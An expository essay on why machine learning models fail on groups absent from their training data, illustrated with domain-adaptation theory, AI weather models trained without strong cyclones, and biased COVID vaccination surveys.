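A bigger test set does not narrow this range. Increasing the test set from 1,000 records to 100,000 reduces the standard error of the 95% figure from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.07, but the true accuracy could still lie anywhere in a ten-point range. If the clinic knows only the average score on its test set, not the score for each group, the range widens to between 80.0% and 96.1%, because the model could be wrong about half of group B. For patients in group C, the data are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

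The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let $\delta$ be the share of cases in use that belong to groups missing from the data, and $R_0$ the error rate on all other cases, in the proportions in which they occur in use. The error rate on the missing cases can be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$(1-\delta)\,R_0 \;\le\; R_Q \;\le\; (1-\delta)\,R_0 + \delta.$$

The range is $\delta$ wide, however much data the developer has. The error bound in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) has a similar term for the part of the new distribution outside the training support. The paper's learning algorithm depends on the assumption that this part is small.

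The economist Charles Manski built a general theory of bounds of this kind, called *partial identification*. A leading example is surveys that some people fail to answer. The researcher first reports the range the data allow without further assumptions, then shows how much each added assumption narrows it. If the clinic assumes the model is right for at least 70% of group C, the range shrinks to between 92.5% and 95.5%. If it assumes the model does as well on C as on A and B, the range becomes a single number, 95%. A stronger assumption gives a more precise answer, but fewer people have reason to accept it.

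Even to calculate the widest range, the clinic must know that group C exists and roughly how large it is. A developer who has never thought of the group would assume $\delta$ is zero.

### The impossibility theorems

The clinic may have more to go on than its archive. When group C patients come in, it records their symptoms and blood results, although it doesn't yet know who has the disease. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether unlabelled data like these can make up for the missing labels. In their setting, a learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution $P$ and unlabelled examples from the distribution in use, $Q$. They considered three assumptions:

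- *Covariate shift*: any given input has the same chance of each label under $P$ and $Q$.
- *Similar inputs*: take any two rules that the learner might choose. The inputs on which those rules disagree are about as common under $P$ as under $Q$. Let $d$ be a measure of the largest difference.
- *A good shared rule*: at least one rule available to the learner has a low error rate under both distributions. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest possible sum of a rule's two error rates.

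Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good shared rule are enough together, because every available rule $h$ satisfies

$$|R_Q(h) - R_P(h)| \le \lambda + d.$$

Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. If a learner can rely only on covariate shift and one of the other two, then for any algorithm and any number of examples of each kind, there is a true labelling for which the error rate is at least 50% at least half the time.

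The proof uses two labelling rules that fit the data equally well. In a row of closely spaced points, the training examples occupy the odd-numbered positions and all have the label 0, while the inputs in use occupy the even-numbered positions. The two sets alternate so finely that they count as similar if the learner may only choose a cut-off and give one label to everything on each side of it. One rule gives every even-numbered point the label 1, and the other gives every even-numbered point the label 0. Covariate shift holds under both rules, since no point occurs in both distributions. The learner receives the same data under either rule, and any prediction for an even-numbered point that is right under one is wrong under the other. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

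The theorems show that these assumptions cannot guarantee success, though they do not rule it out on realistic problems, since real diseases don't alternate from one blood value to the next. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) points out that even the combination that does provide a guarantee is limited in practice, because nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without labels from the distribution in use. The clinic would need diagnoses for group C to check the assumption that lets it do without them. Most of the later error bounds listed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) also contain a term that cannot be estimated.

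A popular approach is to train a network so that its representations of the two sets of inputs can't be told apart. At the clinic, this might make group C look like group A, so the model would give C's patients the predictions that suit A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that making the inputs look similar cannot create labels where the training data have no information. The matching can also discard whatever distinguishes group C's illness, a loss that *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes as unobservable.

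The problem also arises when a group is very rare rather than completely absent. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples would show the same thing if each missing point had a tiny probability in training. A group that makes up one in a million records will probably be missing from an archive of 10,000.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

When several rules fit the data equally well, a learning algorithm still has to return one of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found that such models can behave very differently in other conditions.

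Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone else is still susceptible, and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I,$$

so early case counts determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 10% a day. Both $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ fit this perfectly. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. The form of the model is exactly right in both. The data simply contain no days on which the disease was running out of people to infect. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$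 from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

Neural networks show the same sensitivity to arbitrary choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. They also compared ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their seed. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly on a fifth type absent from that data. The ten models' results also varied more on the fifth camera type than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of pictures from the fifth type does not fully explain the difference.

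Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, reduced the problem to a single input variable. They trained 100 small networks on two examples, input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1. All the networks learned both, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 depended on the random seed. The predictions became much more consistent when the researchers added a little random noise to the training inputs, so that values in between also occurred. The members of a missing group could therefore fall between two familiar groups on every measurement and still be unlike anyone in the training data.

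Large differences between retrained models are a warning sign, but small differences are only weak evidence that the models are right about group C, because models built the same way could all make the same mistake.

### What networks do where they have no data

A network's design largely determines its predictions far from the training data. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU network approximates a curve with straight pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a simple ReLU network's predictions quickly approach a straight line in every direction outside the range of the training data.

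Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on $y = x^2$ for values of $x$ between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network extends its last piece, which has a slope of about 6, and predicts roughly $6x - 9$. Its error is then

$$x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2,$$

which is only 0.25 at $x = 3.5$ but 9 at $x = 6$ and 49 at $x = 10$. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, which are common in language models, continued in nearly straight lines on both sides. At $x = 200$ it predicted about 1,100, and the right answer is 40,000. All three fitted the training range almost perfectly.

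Rocha and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments in which the predictions of networks with many inputs tended towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the single prediction that minimises the average training loss. Such a model would give group C patients a prediction near the archive's overall disease rate. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a wild prediction, because people are less likely to question a plausible number.

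None of these behaviours is always wrong. Extending a line is correct at any distance if the true relationship is a straight line. A ReLU network can also learn $y = |x|$ and continue it accurately if the training data include the corner at zero. Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for exact success: the network must be able to represent the true rule, and the training data must distinguish that rule from the others the network can represent. A network that can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth still can't continue the pattern after training on three. For group C, the second condition fails unless something outside the data links the groups.

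### Methods tested on absent attributes

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets, three of which have test data with attributes absent from training. One has unfamiliar backgrounds, another has pairings of object and setting that never occurred in training, and the third, Living17, tests whether a network can recognise a class of animal from kinds absent from training. They also tried rebalancing the groups or labels, separately for a network's final layer and for the rest of the network.

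| Main problem in the training data | Change in worst-group accuracy from rebalancing the final layer | Change from rebalancing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Rare labels | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Rare attributes | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Absent attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The result in the last row is expected, because rebalancing has no examples of an absent attribute to use. Yang and colleagues conclude that the field has made no progress on this problem. That is slightly too strong for Living17, where one method raised worst-group accuracy from 27.7% to 33.1%, but the gains on the other two datasets were small.

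Two years later, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, reported much larger gains. They replaced a trained network's final layer with 15 simple classifiers, which they pushed to rely on different features, and averaged the results. They applied this to a network with standard training and to one that they had trained for longer on more varied versions of the pictures. Worst-group accuracy was:

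| Dataset | Standard network | With the ensemble | Better-trained network | With the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar backgrounds (ImageNetBG) | 76.8% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| New pairings of object and setting (NICO++) | 35.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| New kinds of animal (Living17) | 48.0% | 54.0% | 53.3% | 63.0% |

Better ordinary training alone gives nearly all of the improvement on unfamiliar backgrounds. The result on new pairings is weaker than it looks because the ensemble learns from the validation data. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) notes that the training data contain only 337 of this dataset's 360 pairings, but the validation data contain all of them, so the ensemble could learn from the pairings that were supposed to be missing. Its score of exactly 50.0% in every run also suggests that the worst group has very few test pictures.

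The gains on Living17 are the best evidence that the method helps with something new, but the network had probably seen the "new" animals before. To and colleagues started from a pretrained network, and the usual pretraining collection is ImageNet, which also supplied Living17's pictures. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with larger and more diverse pretraining collections, perhaps partly because these leave fewer attributes absent.

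Unlabelled data can help when only some combinations are missing. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*, describe a training set in which every 2 is purple and every 4 is green or red. A classifier can tell these digits apart by colour alone and still fit all the labelled data. They added unlabelled pictures that included the missing combinations, then trained a network to represent the labelled and unlabelled pictures so similarly that a second network could not tell them apart. This did better than the methods they compared it with. It relies on the assumption that colour has no bearing on which digit a picture shows, and the clinic can't simply assume the same about a patient's group and the disease.

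### The case for expecting success anyway

The best reply to this argument is that the two rules for group C were never equally believable. People in group C have the same organs as everyone else, so a disease that changes the blood of groups A and B will probably change theirs in a similar way. A rule that makes an exception for one group needs a reason, and a learning algorithm biased towards simpler rules will not usually produce such a rule. This bias often leads to the right answer. For example, models have predicted the energies of iron compounds without training on iron, and CLIP recognised some drawings after training almost entirely on photographs.

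Results from known groups can also strengthen the case. Suppose developers repeatedly train a model without one group and test it on that group, and it succeeds all $k$ times. If the groups are like random draws from a larger population of groups, and the developers began with no idea how often such models succeed, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of success on the next group at

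$$\frac{k+1}{k+2},$$

which is 75% after two groups and 95% after 20. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the archive could not change the odds between two rules. What carries the evidence over to group C is the assumption that the groups are like random draws, and data from the other groups cannot test whether that holds for C.

Groups are often missing for a reason. Twenty successes on other groups are good evidence about group C if its records are missing because a filing cabinet was lost, but poor evidence if its patients used to go to a specialist hospital because the disease takes an unusual course in them. The clinic's doctors may well know which is true, but they did not learn it from the archive's diagnoses.

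The reply shows that a model can succeed on a group missing from its training data, and that someone with good background knowledge can reasonably expect it to, but not that the model has succeeded. The test on the archive cannot confirm that expectation, because the model scores 95% whether it is right about everyone in group C or wrong about all of them.

### Missing from training, or from the test as well

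If group C were missing only from the training data, the clinic could use an out-of-distribution test to detect the model's failure on that group. Suppose a second hospital supplies data on 100 group C patients with confirmed diagnoses, and the model is correct for 60 of them. Its accuracy on group C is about 60%, with a standard error of 5 points. If these patients resemble the clinic's own, the model's accuracy on all the clinic's patients is about 91.5%, give or take half a point, instead of anywhere between 85.5% and 95.5%.

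| Group C in training | Group C in the test | What the developer can learn about group C |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model's accuracy, if the test has enough of these patients and scores them separately |
| No | No | Nothing from the score: this is a blind spot |
| Yes | No | Nothing from the score, although the model had a chance to learn |

The experiments with withheld chemical elements, drawings, camera types and backgrounds belong in the first row. Researchers can measure performance on a withheld group only if they have labelled examples of it, so all the evidence on how models handle missing groups comes from groups that someone had already collected. Groups that nobody has collected may be easier or harder, and researchers can't tell which from any benchmark built from existing data.

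## What weather models do with storms they never saw

Researchers can measure how much a missing group hurts a model's performance by removing a group they have data on and retraining the model. Weather suits this experiment because archives cover the whole world for decades and include the weather that followed every old forecast.

Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. AI weather models mostly don't use these equations. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead. For longer forecasts, they use each prediction as the next input. Their average scores now match or beat those of the best conventional programs. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026)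 cites a comparison in which GraphCast, an AI model, did better on 90% of 1,380 measures.

Those averages mostly reflect ordinary weather. The equations hold for a storm of any strength, but a learned model depends on its training examples. Messori and colleagues describe an early example of the problem from 2019, in which a network that could imitate a simple chaotic system almost perfectly did very badly on any behaviour the researchers had left out of its training.

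### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could learn to forecast the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. Meteorologists grade these storms, which include hurricanes and typhoons, from Category 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa); lower pressure means a stronger storm. In the ERA5 dataset, pressures below 988 hPa correspond roughly to Category 3 and above, and pressures below 970 hPa to Category 5.

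They made four reduced versions of the data for 1979 to 2015. They trained five models on the full data and five on each reduced version, 25 in all, using different random starting weights for the five models in each group. They then tested the models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training set | What they removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
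| Random removal | A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same as the full version |
| No strong cyclones | All times with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Times with such a pressure in that basin | Well below 970 hPa for many of that basin's storms |
| None in the North Atlantic | Times with such a pressure in that basin | Well below 970 hPa for many of that basin's storms |

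The version trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day, while a storm was still within the range of its training data. Once the real storm approached 988 hPa, the forecast storm almost stopped intensifying. At their strongest, the forecast storms were typically about 10 hPa or more too weak, and the forecasts predicted less than half of the fall in pressure from 988 to 970 hPa. When the forecast started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in its training data.

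Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. The researchers ran 255 forecasts of the storm with each version, using five models and 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal versions reached Category 5, although about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong cyclones kept the storm's pressure above 980 hPa for five days, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm, and a forecaster would have seen no sign that anything was wrong. For other storms, a few of that version's forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

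The random-removal version rules out a smaller training set as the explanation. On the standard scores, all three versions forecast global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms about equally well, and the version trained without strong cyclones predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the full version. A developer comparing the models on those scores would have had no reason to reject the one that made Category 5 storms far too weak.

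### Why low pressure elsewhere did not help

The training set without strong cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because Sun and colleagues removed them only from the tropics, and storms in the middle latitudes often reach such pressures. These storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Winds strengthen markedly as the pressure falls in the tropics, but low pressure in the middle latitudes often comes with light winds. A developer who checked the training data one variable at a time would have found that it covered the pressures of a Category 5 storm, but it lacked the pattern of wind, pressure and moisture that comes with them in the tropics.

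One might suspect that the model failed because it had not learned the physics of cyclones. Sun and colleagues checked a relation called gradient-wind balance, which holds approximately in real storms above the lowest layer of air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $V$ the speed of the wind around the centre, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward force on the circling air. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this relation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecast storms did not, and the full version was no more consistent with it than the version trained without strong cyclones. The full version forecast Category 5 storms much better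 without having learned the relation any better, so its advantage seems to come from having trained on storms of similar strength.

### Extrapolation and translocation

The two versions that each lacked strong cyclones in only one basin did much better. Each forecast that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, whether the forecast began before or after the storm passed 988 hPa. The version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 storms there. It did worse on the rest, perhaps because about half of the strong-cyclone data comes from the Western Pacific, so this version had far fewer examples to learn from. Sun and colleagues found the success surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so the model could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.

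Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) name the two tasks in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. *Extrapolation* means forecasting an event stronger than anything comparable in the training data. *Translocation* means forecasting an event new to one region by drawing on similar events in other regions. In the terms used for objects and viewing angles, translocation involves a missing combination, since the ocean and the kind of storm both appear in training but never together, whereas extrapolation involves a kind of storm that is absent altogether.

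A storm flooded Dubai in April 2024. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain in a day, about a year and a half's worth. The storm brought roughly twice as much rain as any in the region's training data, yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on similar storms elsewhere in the world and found no evidence of extrapolation. A third model, FuXi, underestimated the rain, so training on similar storms does not guarantee a good forecast.

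The cyclone experiment is stronger evidence of translocation than the Dubai case, because its researchers controlled what the model trained on. A storm unprecedented in Dubai's records may still be well covered by the training data of a model that learns from the whole world.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on a far larger number of local extremes. They divided the land, excluding Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell $c$ and calendar month $m$, the heat record is the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017:

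$$r_{c,m} = \max_{t \,\in\, m,\; 1979\text{–}2017} x_{c,t}.$$

Cold and wind records are defined in the same way as heat records. For 2020, ERA5 contains 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, although one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring grid cells.

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave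 as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in their training data.

There is another explanation for errors that grow with the record. These AI models each issue a single forecast, and they learned by minimising average error, so they aim at the average of the possible outcomes. Let the day's departure from normal be $x = m + e$, where $m$ is the part that anyone could have predicted and $e$ is chance. The best possible forecast is $m$. If both parts follow independent normal distributions with mean zero, the average forecast on days when the departure turned out to be $x$ is

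$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid x] = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2}\,x.$$

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that growing underprediction on days that turn out to be extreme doesn't prove that a model is unable to extrapolate. For example, if 80% of the variance is predictable, even the best possible forecast falls short by an average of 1 degree when the temperature departs from normal by 5 degrees, and by 2 degrees when it departs by 10.

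The same argument does not explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation of one possible future. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this gives it an advantage on records, because it does not smooth extremes away. But an ideal simulation would be $m + e'$, where $e'$ is a new random draw, independent of the actual $e$. On record days it would fall short by the same average amount as $m$, and its errors would be larger. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to predict extremes too often, or a favourable choice of reference data.

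The choice of reference data accounts for much of the result on temperature. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against its own estimate of the starting conditions, as is usual. They also scored HRES and operational versions of two AI models against the HRES estimates alone, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when both were scored against ERA5, but larger errors when the HRES estimates were used. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

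### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models are probabilistic: they produce dozens of possible futures, so a record can appear in some of them even if the average stays below it. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such models with the European Centre's ensemble of 50 physics-based simulations, using records broken in 2022. They scored each forecast by

$$\int_{r}^{\infty}\big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz,$$

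where $r$ is the old record, $x$ is the value that occurred, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score penalises a forecast that gave too little probability to a record that occurred, and also one that gave too much to a record that didn't.

Two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the four models scored better than the ensemble at the level of the old record, but two of these lost their advantage in longer-range forecasts of larger records.

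The AI models' advantage on heat was even greater for temperatures far above the old record, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 28 observations exceeded the record by two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. Much of the advantage came from fewer false alarms, because the physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 observations, WeatherNext 2, a leading AI model, scored 18% worse than the physics ensemble.

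Wessel and colleagues counted how often a record-high temperature exceeded every simulated future. This happened for 39% to 45% of records with the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, but only 9% to 17% with WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's rate to between 9% and 16%, so its misses were largely correctable, although the AI models still had better overall scores. The gap was smaller for records measured at 5,778 weather stations, where the rate was 62% to 63% for the uncorrected physics ensemble and 50% to 52% for the AI models.

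These results overturn the general claim that AI models cannot forecast weather beyond local records, at least for temperature, but they do not show that the models can extrapolate in Sun and colleagues' sense. A temperature that breaks the June record in northern Siberia is ordinary in much of the world, so the models may have succeeded by translocation. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

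### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, so global averages reveal little about them. They evaluated three probabilistic AI models and the physics ensemble on the cyclones themselves. For each storm, they turned the simulated positions into a map of probability density and scored each model by the density at the storm's actual position.

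All the models tracked 41 storms from 2025 often enough for a comparison. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located the storm better than the physics ensemble in about 90% of cases, and another AI model, GenCast, did so in 78%. Both also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But for most of the forecast period both underestimated the peak winds, while the physics ensemble's average error was under 10%.

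A cyclone's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. This helps to explain why FourCastNet could predict the paths of Category 5 storms without having trained on any strong cyclones. Success at predicting paths is therefore little evidence that a model can handle storms of unfamiliar strength.

The weak winds aren't clear evidence of failed extrapolation either, since nobody had removed strong cyclones from these models' training data. ERA5, on which the models were first trained, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. FGN and the version of GenCast tested on the 2025 storms were trained further on the European Centre's more detailed estimates, but the strengths of their simulated storms stayed close to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training data still influence the models. If so, the problem is closer to inaccurate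 training data than to missing storms.

The models preserved the relation between wind and pressure. Across simulated storms, the rank correlation between the strongest wind and the lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. Rank correlation measures how consistently stronger winds go with lower pressures, not whether the wind speed at a given pressure is correct.

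### Generating storms more extreme than the record

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, also removed extreme events from training, but gave their model, StormGen, an easier task than forecasting. StormGen takes the first hours of rain in a storm and a short description of the desired type of storm, then generates possible continuations. Engineers could use these to test flood defences against storms missing from a short local record.

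The researchers trained the model on rainfall over southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, leaving out the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall. These included Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave the model the opening rain of each withheld storm and asked it to generate an extreme storm, without specifying the duration or peak. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the model's 32 continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and peak. This share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe.

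For Hurricane Harvey, StormGen received a single hour of rain and produced 64 continuations. In the median continuation, two Houston watersheds received an average of 268 mm over the next 24 hours, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, whereas FourCastNet made unfamiliar storms too weak.

This is evidence that a generative model can produce rainfall beyond the limits of its training set, but it did so partly because it was asked for an extreme storm. A forecaster doesn't know in advance that a storm will be extreme. The boundary was also set on combinations of duration and peak, so some withheld storms may have had a duration and a peak that each occurred separately in training. It is less clear whether the generated storms improve flood planning. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for how many additional flood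 patterns they cover, and says that its detailed test used altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output.

### Whether the failure is specific to FourCastNet

Forecasts that aim at the average cannot explain the difference between models in the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues trained every version of FourCastNet to minimise the same error. Only the version trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed so badly, so the missing storms caused the additional failure. The comparison also shows that a model can fail this way and still score well globally, however newer models perform.

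It is less certain that a newer model would fail in the same way. Sun and colleagues expect it to, because current models also learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from past examples, and because an independent evaluation found FourCastNet about as good at forecasting cyclones as some newer models. But they tested only one design, which produced a single forecast from each starting point. A probabilistic model trained without strong cyclones might still give a Category 5 storm a small probability, which would be more useful to a forecaster than 255 forecasts that all miss it. None of the 2026 comparisons of probabilistic models tested this, because their models had all been trained on the strong storms in the archive.

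Repeating the experiment would take roughly 700 processor-days, since it used 25 versions of FourCastNet and each took about a week to train on four processors. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because newer models take much more computation to train. They caution that the result may not apply to other kinds of extreme weather. For instance, a model might learn about severe heatwaves from milder ones if both involve the same movements of warm air.

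## People missing from surveys and medical data

The researchers who removed the strongest cyclones from a weather archive still had the records of those storms, so they could measure the effect of the removal. This is rarely possible with data on people, because the missing people usually left no record. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States is an exception, because the authorities counted the doses they gave while people reported in several surveys whether they had received one.

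### Three surveys and an official count

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates of vaccine uptake from three online surveys of American adults with the count kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
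| Typical number of answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 per wave | 1,000 per wave |
| Who could take part | Active Facebook users | Households whose email address or phone number the Census Bureau had | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for members who had no internet |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

By the usual formula, the margin of error was about 0.2 percentage points for Delphi-Facebook and about 3 points for Axios-Ipsos. The CDC's count fell within the margin of the small Axios-Ipsos survey in 10 of its 11 waves. The two large surveys overestimated vaccination by far more than their margins allowed. The CDC's count had flaws, such as late reports from the states, but even a 10% error would not explain a gap of 17 points.

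An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows how a survey can be so large and so wrong. Let $N$ be the number of adults in the country and $n$ the number who answer. For each adult, let $Y$ be 1 if the person has had a dose and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if the survey recorded an answer from that person and 0 otherwise. Write $f = n/N$ for the share who answered, $\bar Y_n$ for the average among them and $\bar Y_N$ for the true average. Across the whole population, the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ is

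$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y) = \frac1N\sum_i R_iY_i - f\,\bar Y_N = f\,(\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N).$$

A covariance is also a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting this and dividing by $f$ gives

$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \rho_{Y,R}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_Y.$$

The first factor, the *data defect correlation*, measures data quality by how strongly answering the survey is correlated with having had a dose. The second measures data quantity. The third measures how much people differ; the more they differ, the harder the average is to estimate. The identity is pure algebra, so it holds for any sample.

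Suppose, in round numbers, that half of 255 million adults have had a dose, and that a survey answered by 250,000 people puts the share at 67%. The second factor is 31.9 and the third is 0.5, so the correlation is $0.17/(31.9\times0.5)$, or about 0.011. That is small, but much larger than in a random sample, where the correlation is typically around $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.00006. A correlation of 0.011 arises here if about one in 760 vaccinated adults and one in 1,500 unvaccinated adults answer the survey.

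The average of a random sample of $m$ people has an expected squared error of about $\sigma_Y^2/m$. Setting this equal to the survey's squared error gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

$$m = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{(\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N)^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.17^2} \approx 9.$$

Bradley and colleagues' own calculation likewise put the Delphi-Facebook survey's equivalent random sample at fewer than 10 people in April 2021.

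As long as vaccinated adults are twice as likely to respond, the estimate stays near 67% whether 2,500 people answer or 2.5 million. The margin of error still shrinks as more people answer, because the usual formula accounts only for how much the estimate would vary between repeats of the same survey, not for the bias that every repeat would share.

### Who did not answer

Some groups were present in the wrong proportions. In March 2021, adults with no education beyond high school made up 39% of the population but only 19% of Delphi-Facebook's respondents. The survey did not weight its answers by education, so their share was still only 21% after weighting. In the Census survey, 39% of these adults said they had received a vaccine dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees.

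The Census survey weighted by education and race, but in late May it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points. The people who answered must have differed from others with the same education and race. Bradley and colleagues suggest that rural residents and supporters of one political party may have been less likely both to respond and to get a dose, but neither large survey weighted for these traits.

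Other people had no chance of being included, namely adults who did not use Facebook and, in the Census survey, the roughly 19% of households for which the Bureau had no contact details. Weights can represent them only on the assumption that they resemble people who could take part. The survey data can't show how much of the error came from missing these people and how much from those who ignored the invitation.

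Holding back some of the survey answers as a test set would have confirmed the wrong figure. Even an external check could have missed the error, since the two large surveys were only about three percentage points apart in mid-May. The CDC's count revealed the error because it included vaccinated people whether or not they answered a survey.

*Big Data, Big Problems*, a reply to the paper, objects that no single number can say whether a survey suits every purpose.

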